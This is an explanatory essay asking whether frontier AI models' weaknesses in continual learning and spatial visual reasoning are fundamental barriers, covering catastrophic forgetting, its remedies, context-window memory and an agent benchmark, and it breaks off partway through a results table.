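# Continual learning and visual perspective in frontier AI models: engineering problems or fundamental barriers?

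## What the two gaps are and what "fundamental" could mean

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Most grew out of language models, programs that predict text, and many are now multimodal, meaning they also take images, and sometimes sound or video, as input. They can write software and prove theorems, but they have two weaknesses that seem odd given those strengths. After training ends, they retain almost nothing from the work they do. They also make mistakes about pictures that people rarely make, especially when the answer depends on depth or on someone else's viewpoint.

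Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, named both weaknesses in December 2025 on the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), presented by Hannah Fry. His minimum standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. He described current systems as uneven. They handle some 150 languages and can give facts about the New Zealand suburb where he grew up, but they are poor at continual learning and shaky at reasoning about what is in a scene. Legg saw no "fundamental blockers" to fixing any of this and expected the work to take a number of years.

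His example for learning was a new employee, who isn't expected to know everything on arrival but does have to pick the job up over time. For vision he gave two examples. In the first, a model is given a picture of a red car and a blue car and asked which car is bigger. The blue one may take up less of the picture only because it is farther away, which people allow for without noticing. In the second, the model is given a diagram of nodes connected by lines and asked how many lines leave one node. A person looks from point to point and counts. In both cases the model can name the objects (recognising cats and dogs stopped being hard some time ago), but it struggles when the answer depends on how the parts of the picture relate to each other.

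These are separate problems. The learning gap concerns what a model carries over from one task to the next, while the visual gap shows up within a single answer about one picture. A model could remember everything it has done and still misjudge the cars, or read every picture correctly and still lose a day's work overnight. The two gaps belong together only because people find both things easy. AI researchers have known this pattern, in which machines struggle with what people find easy, for decades as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The computer scientist Yann LeCun restates it in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, where he says that computers can play chess and solve integrals, and a language model can pass the bar exam, but that model can't learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can. If the paradox holds, how easy people find a task is a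 poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine, and it doesn't show what kind of remedy the machine needs.

Either gap alone would keep a model below Legg's standard. He would first test the system on a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known. If it passed, he would give a team a month or two, with full access to the system's internals, to find any ordinary mental task it still fails. If the team found one, the system would not meet the standard, however good it was at mathematics.

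### How developers train, freeze and deploy a model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and the largest models have a trillion or more. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is noise.

Pretraining starts with text, which software cuts into tokens. A token is the unit a model reads and writes: a piece of a word or, in a multimodal model, an encoded patch of an image. The network reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token really did come next and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. For each weight, calculus shows whether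 a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have reduced the loss, and the program moves all the weights a small step that way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is the full set of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (one for each weight) and η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each step is tiny, so learning this way is slow.

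Developers then fine-tune the network, first training it to follow instructions, then letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing what works. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, observes that over the past year these later stages have started to use more computing power than pretraining.

When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the developer copies them onto many machines, so every user gets the same ones. The deployed network still predicts tokens, but a training program no longer corrects it. It reads the tokens it has been given, produces one more, adds it to the end and reads again. The context window is the limited stretch of tokens the network can take into account at one time. It has to hold the instructions, the conversation, any documents or pictures, and the model's own output so far.

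Information in the window affects the model immediately. If you type in the rules of a card game you just invented, the model can start playing without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. But the next conversation starts with an empty window, unless the harness (the software around the model that controls what it sees and remembers) has saved notes and puts them back in. Either way, the weights are the same on the hundredth day of use as on the first.

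In 2023, two years before the podcast with Fry, Legg described what is missing from this arrangement. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him which human abilities the usual tests overlooked, and one of his answers was episodic memory. Legg compared the context window to working memory, and the weights to the synapses of the brain's cortex, which things get "baked into very slowly". People have another system in between, which depends on the hippocampus and learns specific things very fast. It lets someone hear a name today and remember it tomorrow. The models, he said, "miss something in the middle", and developers were making context windows longer to compensate. Legg thought the brain keeps the two kinds of learning apart because storing a particular fact quickly and extracting general patterns over a lifetime are different optimisation problems that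 conflict with each other. He thought a single system might conceivably do both.

Continual learning means getting better through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier learning. This definition does not specify where the learning is stored. Genewein and colleagues note that some people use the term very broadly, to include any output a system can store and reuse, such as scratchpads and database entries, even if the weights do not change. A frozen model that keeps good notes already learns continually in this sense, at least a little, but it does not learn at all if learning has to change the weights. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same system learns continually only because they define the term differently.

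### Three diagnoses

A "blocker" could be several different things. A scaling or data problem is a failure that larger models, more training or the right examples would remove. A design problem needs a new algorithm or architecture, though nothing known rules one out. A fundamental barrier is a limit that no change of scale, data or design within trained neural networks would lift. Applied to Legg's examples, the three come out like this:

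| Diagnosis | The two cars | The new job |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling or data problem | The model has seen too few pictures that force it to weigh size against distance. | The model has had too little practice at using its notes and earlier attempts. |
| Design problem | The model needs a better way of turning an image into something it can reason about. | The model needs a memory store and a safe way of training its contents into the weights. |
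| Fundamental barrier | No trained network could ever make such judgements as reliably as people do. | Any trained network that kept on learning would have to lose old skills. |

The best evidence for a scaling problem is a curve. Researchers test models of increasing size and plot how often they fail. Performance often follows approximate power laws in the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power, as Genewein and colleagues point out. A simple version for the error rate E of a model with N weights is

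$$E(N) = E_\infty + a\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where a and α are constants that researchers fit to the results, and E∞ is the error that would remain in an infinitely large model. If E∞ is no higher than the human error rate, size alone would close the gap eventually. If it is higher, bigger versions of the same thing never will. The exponent matters just as much in practice. Take α = 0.1, a value picked only for illustration. Halving the removable part of the error then takes a model about a thousand times larger, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. A failure can be a scaling problem on paper and still need some other remedy, because nobody can pay for the scaling.

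Such curves are easy to misread. Simple scaling laws sometimes break down, and Genewein and colleagues cite analyses in which sudden jumps in ability turned out to come from how researchers scored the test. Suppose a question about a diagram takes ten correct steps and only the final answer counts. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will answer about 11% of the questions correctly. At 95% per step, it will answer about 60%. That jump looks like a new ability, although the model only got steadily better at each step. A score near zero can also hide progress on the individual steps, so a flat line is weak evidence that scale has stopped helping.

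One way to test whether a gap comes from missing data is to check whether training transfers to new cases. Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of street photographs labeled with every car's true size, then ask it about boats, cars in a pencil drawing, or the same street seen from a rooftop. If the model stays accurate, it had mainly lacked examples. If its accuracy collapses, it probably learned a shortcut that worked in the training pictures, such as treating whatever is lower in the frame as nearer. One such failure doesn't show whether the examples were too narrow or the model's design can't represent the general rule.

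The best evidence that a failure comes from a model's design is that changing the method removes it, while a model with the same size and data but the old method still fails. Success in a small network is encouraging, but the method also has to work in a frontier model at a price a developer would pay. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence, because ten years of them would be consistent with either a hard problem or an impossible one.

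Establishing a fundamental barrier would require a broad proof, or something close to one. A theorem about one architecture shows only that developers need a different one. Genewein and colleagues mention limits of this kind, which come from complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires) and which a new architecture might overcome. Even a theorem about every architecture might not settle the matter. Genewein and colleagues give NP-hard problems as an example of tasks where adding computing power is ineffective. Nobody has a method that solves these problems quickly in every case, but people often solve them with rules of thumb and approximations. A limit on the worst cases can therefore leave ordinary cases solvable, and Legg's standard requires only ordinary human performance.

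Legg told Patel that human intelligence must be possible "because it exists in the world". People learn new things for decades without forgetting their first language, and they can see depth in a flat photograph. So no law of physics forbids either ability. But I don't think this shows that current technology can achieve both.

The argument from brains is strong against a limit on all physical systems, and it extends to machines if computers can reproduce what brains do. It is much weaker against a limit on trained neural networks in particular, because brains have separate systems for fast and slow learning and were not trained by the procedure described above.

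### Which diagnosis Legg gave

Fry asked Legg whether reliability only required bigger models or more data, and he answered that no single thing would be enough. For visual reasoning, he proposed collecting examples that require it, so that "the models learn how to do it". He is attributing the gap to a lack of suitable data, and the transfer test applies directly to that claim.

For continual learning he proposed a different approach, in which new information might first go into a retrieval system, a sort of episodic memory, and later be trained back into the underlying model. Legg said this takes algorithmic and architectural changes as well as data. In 2023, Patel had asked him whether scale would supply the missing memory or whether it needed a specific solution. Legg expected the solution to be "architectural in nature", because current architectures lacked what the job required. So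 although he claims that nothing fundamental stands in the way, he thinks continual learning needs design changes and not just scale.

Genewein and colleagues take a similar view. They report a relatively broad consensus that today's recipe, even with retrieval, tools and longer reasoning added, will not reach human-level AGI, and they list continual learning among the missing ingredients. They class continual learning as an evolution of the current paradigm because a large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures. Both kinds of change would be answers to a design problem, but a paradigm shift would replace more of the present system. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wants agents to learn continuously from their own experience, also calls the forgetting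 that comes with new training "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Legg's view is an informed forecast from someone whose company builds these systems. On the podcast he said that metrics were improving in a number of these areas, but he gave no figures. His record on the learning gap is mixed so far. In 2023 he saw relatively clear paths to fixing most of the models' shortcomings, including memory, but at the end of 2025 continual learning was still on his list. By September 2026 the tone was more confident. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a launch essay in which the institute's three directors, including Legg, concede that current systems fail at some basic tasks but write that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". That same month, Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare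 AGI achieved.

His remedy for learning combines a store with training that puts the store's contents back into the weights. The training is harder to build than the store, for which retrieval systems already exist, because the small updates that teach a network something new also change the weights its old abilities depend on.

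## Why further training makes a network forget

A network with two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results, so its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0), whose correct output is 1. The weights w = (1, 0) solve it. Task B has one example, the input (1, 1), whose correct output is 0. With the weights that solve task A, the network outputs 1 for this input, so its weights must change to solve task B.

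Suppose training continues on task B alone. For the loss L = ½(w·x − y)², where y is the correct output, the slopes are

$$\nabla L = (w\cdot x - y)\,x$$

The error is 1 and both inputs are 1, so gradient descent lowers both weights equally. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves them to (0.9, −0.1). Later steps get smaller as the error shrinks, and the weights settle at (0.5, −0.5), where the output on task B is exactly right. But the output on task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

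The network could have learned both tasks, because w = (1, −1) solves both. Any two weights that add up to zero solve B, and gradient descent went to the closest such pair. The network forgot A because the training on B contained nothing from A. If training includes A's example alongside B's, the combined loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₁ + w₂)², and its only minimum is (1, −1). Whenever B's example lowers the first weight, A's example raises it again, until the whole change is in the second weight. Researchers call mixing earlier examples into new training "replay".

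The tasks interfered because both use the first weight. If B's input had been (0, 1), training on it would have changed only the second weight and not affected A. Likewise, in large networks, a small training step on one task barely affects another if the two tasks' gradients are at right angles.

A third task, C, has input (0, 1) and correct output 0. It requires the second weight to be 0, while A and B together require it to be −1. No pair of weights solves all three tasks, and replaying all three examples leads to (⅔, −⅓), where every output is off by a third. Because this network lacks the capacity for all three tasks, replay can only spread the error across them, and the remedy is more weights.

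### Early work and the main defences

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. They taught a small network to add one to a digit. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly lost the sums it had learned first. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid this with complementary learning systems, the same fast and slow pair that Legg described to Patel. In their theory, the hippocampus replays stored experiences to the cortex, so the cortex learns from a mixture of new and old.

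Replay in machines is the most direct defence against forgetting. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Models* that it approximates training on all the tasks at once, but that it takes storage and raises privacy concerns when developers have to keep the raw examples. For language models, a small amount of old text can be enough. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Continual Learning in Transition* a method that combines a small replay buffer with a learning rate (the step size η) that rises again when the new text arrives. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new text this way with almost no loss of performance on the old text.

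Developers who adapt someone else's model usually don't have its training data. But a language model can generate text that resembles it, and Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used such text for replay. Before each new task they froze a copy of the model and sampled text from it. Then they trained on

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

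where the second term applies to the replayed text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero if they are identical. The penalty therefore keeps the model's predictions on old kinds of text where they were, and λ sets how strictly.

Marek and colleagues first taught a model with 2 million weights four tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, each new task wiped out the earlier ones, but replaying samples the model had generated itself eliminated the forgetting. They then taught Verilog, a language for describing hardware, to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. They generated replay text by giving the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text such as the start of a medical abstract or a piece of Python code. Penalising divergence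 from the original model on these samples almost entirely prevented scores from dropping on three tests of science and general knowledge. The choice of loss also mattered. When they replayed text from another model's training data and used the ordinary next-token loss, the model forgot more than it did with no replay, possibly because it had two new kinds of text to learn.

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, does without old examples while the network learns the new task. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered before:

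$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here θ*_A is the network's weights after training on task A, and F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the network's outputs on A are to weight i. In the two-weight network, F is (1, 0) because A's second input is zero. The penalty holds the first weight at 1 and lets the second change, so training on B ends at (1, −1) without reusing A's example.

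The penalty works less well when the correct output depends on a combination of weights. If the two inputs are swapped, A is (1, 1) with correct output 1, which the network has solved with weights (0.5, 0.5), and B is (1, 0) with correct output 0. The weights (0, 1) would solve both. A depends only on the sum of the weights, but the penalty has no term for the sum. Because F is (1, 1), it pulls each weight toward 0.5 separately. With λ = 1, training ends at (0.25, 0.5), which gives 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B.

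Language models seem to have some of this overlap. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on summarisation and code completion. The two tasks relied on largely different weights when separate copies of the model each learned one task, but the important weights overlapped more when a single copy learned one task after the other. Their method, which is related to elastic weight consolidation, makes smaller updates to weights that earlier tasks rely on, and it forgot less than the methods they compared it with.

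Low-rank updates limit the change in another way. The usual version, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model uses W + AB. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 131,072, less than one percent as many. Training them takes fewer resources, but such a small correction can still make the model forget. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a 205-million-weight model, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more.

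Their experiments also hit the limit that task C illustrates. They pretrained two models with 6 million weights each, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and then taught both Spanish with the divergence penalty. The first improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Language models typically store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model this size holds at most about 3 megabytes, and 100 billion tokens of text had nearly filled the second one. With spare capacity and the old data (or a good imitation of it), these models learned without forgetting, which is evidence against a fundamental barrier, at least for a few rounds of training at small scale.

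### The tokens that new text leaves out

In October 2026 Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to one part of the network. A language model keeps a list of numbers, called an output embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it multiplies its internal state h by each token's embedding w_t, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss for one embedding is

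$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$$

where p_t is the probability the model gave token t, and the bracketed term is 1 if t was the right token and 0 otherwise. If a token never occurs in the new text, that term is always 0. Every step then pushes the token's score down, and no step pushes it back up.

The pushes are tiny because p_t is tiny. But most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸. For example, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ produces about 91% of a full step, so the embedding drifts nearly as fast as one with much larger gradients.

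To test this, Han and colleagues trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean while holding one group of weights fixed at a time. In five models with between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings had almost no effect. Then they raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only, which cuts the step in the illustration to about 0.1% of full size. This removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models from four families, with up to 12 billion weights. That range excludes an eighth model, with 160 million weights, which collapsed at the learning rate they had picked for it. In two of six repeated runs on the 410-million-weight model, the change removed little of the forgetting and the model learned less Korean.

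The finding applies when the new text leaves out much of the old vocabulary. When the new text was English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed only 2.7% of the forgetting in one model and 0.3% in another. Most of the damage in that case was in the body of the network, where the same weights carry old and new abilities, and limiting how fast they change can also slow learning. Forgetting in the Korean case, though, looks like a design problem that is very easy to fix. The fix has to be applied during training, because editing the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost. Adding replay, with 1% of old text mixed in, raised the share of forgetting removed in a Qwen model from 69.5% to 79.8%.

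A model can score worse on an old task after further training while still having the knowledge the task needs. Hou and colleagues describe work on this "spurious forgetting", in which the model no longer applies that knowledge as the test requires but can recover quickly. A falling score may therefore overstate how much knowledge the training has destroyed.

### Whether larger models forget less

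Two accounts of how model size affects forgetting appear to contradict each other. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained BLOOMZ models of four sizes on five writing tasks, one after another, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. They tested the models' general abilities during this process and calculated the average fall in each score as a percentage of its starting value. On questions about domain knowledge, the fall rose with size, from 9.5% for the model with 1.1 billion weights to 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion.

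Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that interference between tasks is not severe in large models. In wider networks, gradients for different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular, so the tasks interfere less. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, especially in larger models. Developers already train models on very different data during pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Lampinen argues that "these training pipelines simply would not work" if interference were severe.

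Luo and colleagues themselves point to a way of reconciling the two. All four models ended near the level of random guessing on the knowledge questions, which offer four answers. The largest started at 33.1% and fell to 25.6%, while the smallest started at 27.2% and fell to 23.8%. The large model lost more because it had more to lose. The reading tests show this better, because the scores there stayed above the 25% that guessing would give:

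| BLOOMZ model | Reading score before | Reading score after | Average fall, as Luo and colleagues scored it | Share of the above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion weights | 36.8% | 27.3% | 18.0% | 19% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7% | 30.1% | 24.3% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 48.3% | 31.4% | 27.6% | 27% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8% | 33.1% | 26.8% | 34% |

The last column, which is recalculated from the published scores, roughly reverses the trend, with the largest model keeping the most. All four models still forgot badly, but Luo and colleagues used no replay in these runs and the same learning rate for every size. In a different model, LLaMA-7B, the score on one set of knowledge questions fell from 34.7% to 26.8% after further training, but only to 30% when they mixed in 10,000 general instructions.

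The 2023 result therefore doesn't refute Lampinen, but that doesn't mean a bigger model always forgets less. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that larger models consistently forgot less, while *CapTrack* (2026), which tracks many abilities through several kinds of post-training, reports no consistent relationship with size. The findings may differ partly because forgetting depends on spare capacity, for which size is only a proxy. Marek and colleagues found that among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. When they held size fixed and pretrained for longer, forgetting increased. Frontier models are very large, which should reduce forgetting, but developers also train them for a very long time, which should increase it.

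Han and colleagues found that their two largest models forgot little after training on 40 million tokens of Korean, but that is very little text per weight. In a longer run, forgetting in the 12-billion-weight model rose by about 70% between 40 million and 160 million tokens. A large model may simply need more new text before the forgetting becomes visible.

Direct evidence for the mechanism Lampinen proposes comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which Lampinen co-wrote. The researchers pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion weights and inserted an artificial task into the text at controlled intervals. In small models, training on ordinary text overwrote what the model had just learned about the task before the task appeared again. Larger models kept part of it and built on it. The researchers also measured the cosine between the direction that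 improves the task and the gradient from the ordinary text, where zero means the two are at right angles. It averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights and less than 0.0001 in one with a billion. But this was interference within a single training run, and the rare task kept recurring, which is a form of replay.

The argument from working pipelines has a similar weakness. Developers choose the order of the stages, smooth the transitions between them and test the result before release. Their success shows that a model can retain what it learns across a handful of well-prepared stages, but a model that learned from its daily work would get new material in whatever order the work arrived.

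### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce someone else's answers, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model both ways, on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost old abilities.

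Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it keeps the network close to where it started. In a small experiment, a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. For a picture of a 4, it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the starting network spread its answers over all five. One supervised version trained it to answer 0 for every even digit, which changed its probabilities a lot without improving accuracy. Reinforcement learning rewards any even answer, so it can leave the spread as it was. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the starting and trained networks, using only inputs from the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models.

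Two further tests showed that learning from answers the model was already likely to give protected its old abilities. In the first, the researchers worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the starting network's own answers, and supervised learning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, a version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, gave similar results to the full method. Relying on the model's own answers also limits what reinforcement learning can teach. If a model never produces a right answer because it has never encountered the fact in question, there is nothing to reinforce.

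Distance from the starting model may not be the whole explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but finds a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and lost performance. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) challenges the comparison between the two methods by showing that supervised fine-tuning forgets far less with a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per update). On a tool-use task, a gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower than the usual one but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In another test, on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gentle supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Researchers who pick the run with the best score on the new task can therefore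 unknowingly pick one that caused a lot of forgetting.

These results fit together if gentle training also keeps a model near its starting point. Reinforcement learning would then stay near it by default, while supervised learning would need careful settings to do so. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate, but their supervised runs on language models never went below 0.00001, so they may have missed the gentlest settings.

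A low learning rate has drawbacks, however. Marek and colleagues found that a lower rate needs proportionally more steps to reach the same result, and that replaying old data allows fast training with little forgetting. In Han and colleagues' Korean-language experiments, a low learning rate protected old abilities, but the model learned less of the new material. Joshi and colleagues tested skills such as answering chemistry questions and filling in tool calls, for which a model already has most of the necessary knowledge and abilities. Learning a new language requires the model to change much more, and a low learning rate is then no substitute for old data.

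### When a network stops learning

Training a network for too long can also make it worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). They trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs from the ImageNet collection. They tested it on each pair right after training on that pair, so forgetting couldn't lower the score. Although the later tasks were no harder, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, which has no useful hidden layers.

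Several changes build up inside such a network. Some units begin to output zero for every input, and because their gradient is then also zero, training can't reactivate them. Other units become duplicates of each other. The weights also grow, so a training step of the same size has less effect. A new network starts with small, varied random weights, and long training reduces that variety.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting it back. Alongside ordinary training, the program keeps a running estimate of how useful each hidden unit is:

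$$u_i \leftarrow \rho\, u_i + (1-\rho)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here h_i is the unit's output, the w_{ik} are its connections to the next layer, and ρ sets how slowly the estimate changes. Every so often the program replaces a unit with very low usefulness. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's answers. The program also protects it from replacement for a while, since its estimated usefulness is low until it has had time to learn. With this addition, the network kept learning new tasks instead of declining. The method only restores the ability to learn, so old skills still need separate protection.

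It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Lampinen points out that standard techniques such as layer normalisation (keeping the signals inside a network at a steady scale) and weight decay (continually shrinking the weights) can greatly reduce the loss of plasticity. Some researchers also blame the abrupt switches between tasks in these experiments, and expect networks to stay plastic if the data change gradually. Current language models don't resolve the question, because developers train them in a few long stages. By contrast, a model that updated its weights every night would reach its 2,000th round of training after about five and a half years.

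## How a fixed model learns from its context and its notes

A deployed model runs none of these risks, because nobody updates its weights. Anything it learns on the job has to be in the context window or in a store that the harness keeps for it. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions), the researchers use one equation for every kind of continual learning. For a frozen model it becomes

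$$(\theta,\ s_{n+1}) = U(\theta,\ s_n,\ e_n)$$

where θ is the weights, s_n is what the harness has stored after n updates, e_n is the new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into stored material. Since θ is the same on both sides, the system can improve only if the store gets better and the model makes use of it.

### From the context window to notes and back

Suppose a prompt contains the made-up word list "blick red, dax blue, blick". A language model will probably continue with "red", although no training text taught it that pairing. It does this through attention. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k_i of every token so far, and mixes the values v_i according to how well the keys match:

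$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here d is the length of a key, and the attention weights a_i add up to one. An early layer can mark each token with the token before it, so "red" is marked with "blick". In a later layer, the query from the last "blick" matches that mark, "red" gets most of the attention, and the network predicts "red" as the next token. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head. In-context learning in large models involves much more than copying, but it also depends on what the network computes from the tokens in the window.

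Because the attention weights add up to one, adding tokens to the context leaves less attention for each. Suppose the relevant token's score (the number inside the exponential) is 10 higher than that of every other token. It gets 96% of the attention among a thousand others, but only about 2% among a million. Training can widen the gap in scores, and recent models are much better at finding the relevant text in a long context. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) includes a test in which the model must retrieve one of eight similar items hidden in a conversation of between 512,000 and a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%. The test measures whether a model can find a passage, which is only part of learning from it.

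Long contexts also take a lot of memory. To avoid recomputing the keys and values for every new token, the software stores them. Take an invented model with 80 layers that stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each 128 numbers long, at two bytes per number. Every token then takes up

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

and a million tokens take up about 328 gigabytes, for a single conversation. Reading them in requires about 500 billion comparisons between queries and keys in each attention head, and a text twice as long requires four times as many. Developers can reduce these costs by restricting some layers to recent tokens, but those layers then can't use older material directly. Users pay for length as well. OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens, so an agent that carries 250,000 tokens of history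 through another 100 steps would run up $250 at that rate. OpenAI has separate rates for text that its machines have already processed and stored, so the actual bill would differ.

When the window is nearly full, most harnesses use compaction: the model summarises its work so far, and a new window starts with the summary. OpenAI concedes that details can get lost each time, such as the reason an attempted repair didn't work. The model has to choose what to keep before it's clear what will matter, and the losses accumulate. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten. In Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming, Astra can now keep notes that carry over from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

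Notes and searchable archives fail in other ways. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the handling of a memory into writing it, organising and compressing it, retrieving it, and revising it. A model may never write down an observation that later matters. Retrieval software usually looks for entries that resemble the current question, so it can miss a relevant entry that is worded differently. A note that was correct when written stays in the store after the facts change, unless something prompts the model to revise it.

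### How much agents gain from experience

A high score doesn't show that any of this amounts to learning, because a strong model can do well on every task without having learned anything from the one before. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, which appeared in June, therefore ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a reset before every problem. The gain on problem t is

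$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

where r is the reward, "stateful" means that the system kept its experience and "stateless" means that it did not. To compare different kinds of task, the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

The benchmark covers six domains. Agents fix bugs in two code libraries, map which radio channels are in use, estimate survival rates for an invented disease, query an unfamiliar database, play poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecast furniture sales. Each domain has some hidden regularity that agents can discover only by working on the problems. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable.

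In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after k queries scores 1 − k/15, and a wrong one scores zero. To count the verified purchases in electronics, an agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query, while an agent starting afresh needs two or three more to find them. The database changes after question 20, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong. For example, a new price column appears beside the outdated one.

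The best system on this task was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, the company's programming harness. It earned 8.2 of 40 possible points without experience and 22.1 with it, gaining 13.9 of the 31.8 points it had been missing, or 44%.

Across all six domains, the best system, which was also the simplest, captured about a quarter of the available gain. "Plain context" in the table means the whole history stays in the window for as long as it fits. The notepad is a page of notes that the model rewrites as it goes. Mem0 is software that extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem.

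| Model | Plain context | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested | 23.9% (Claude Code) |
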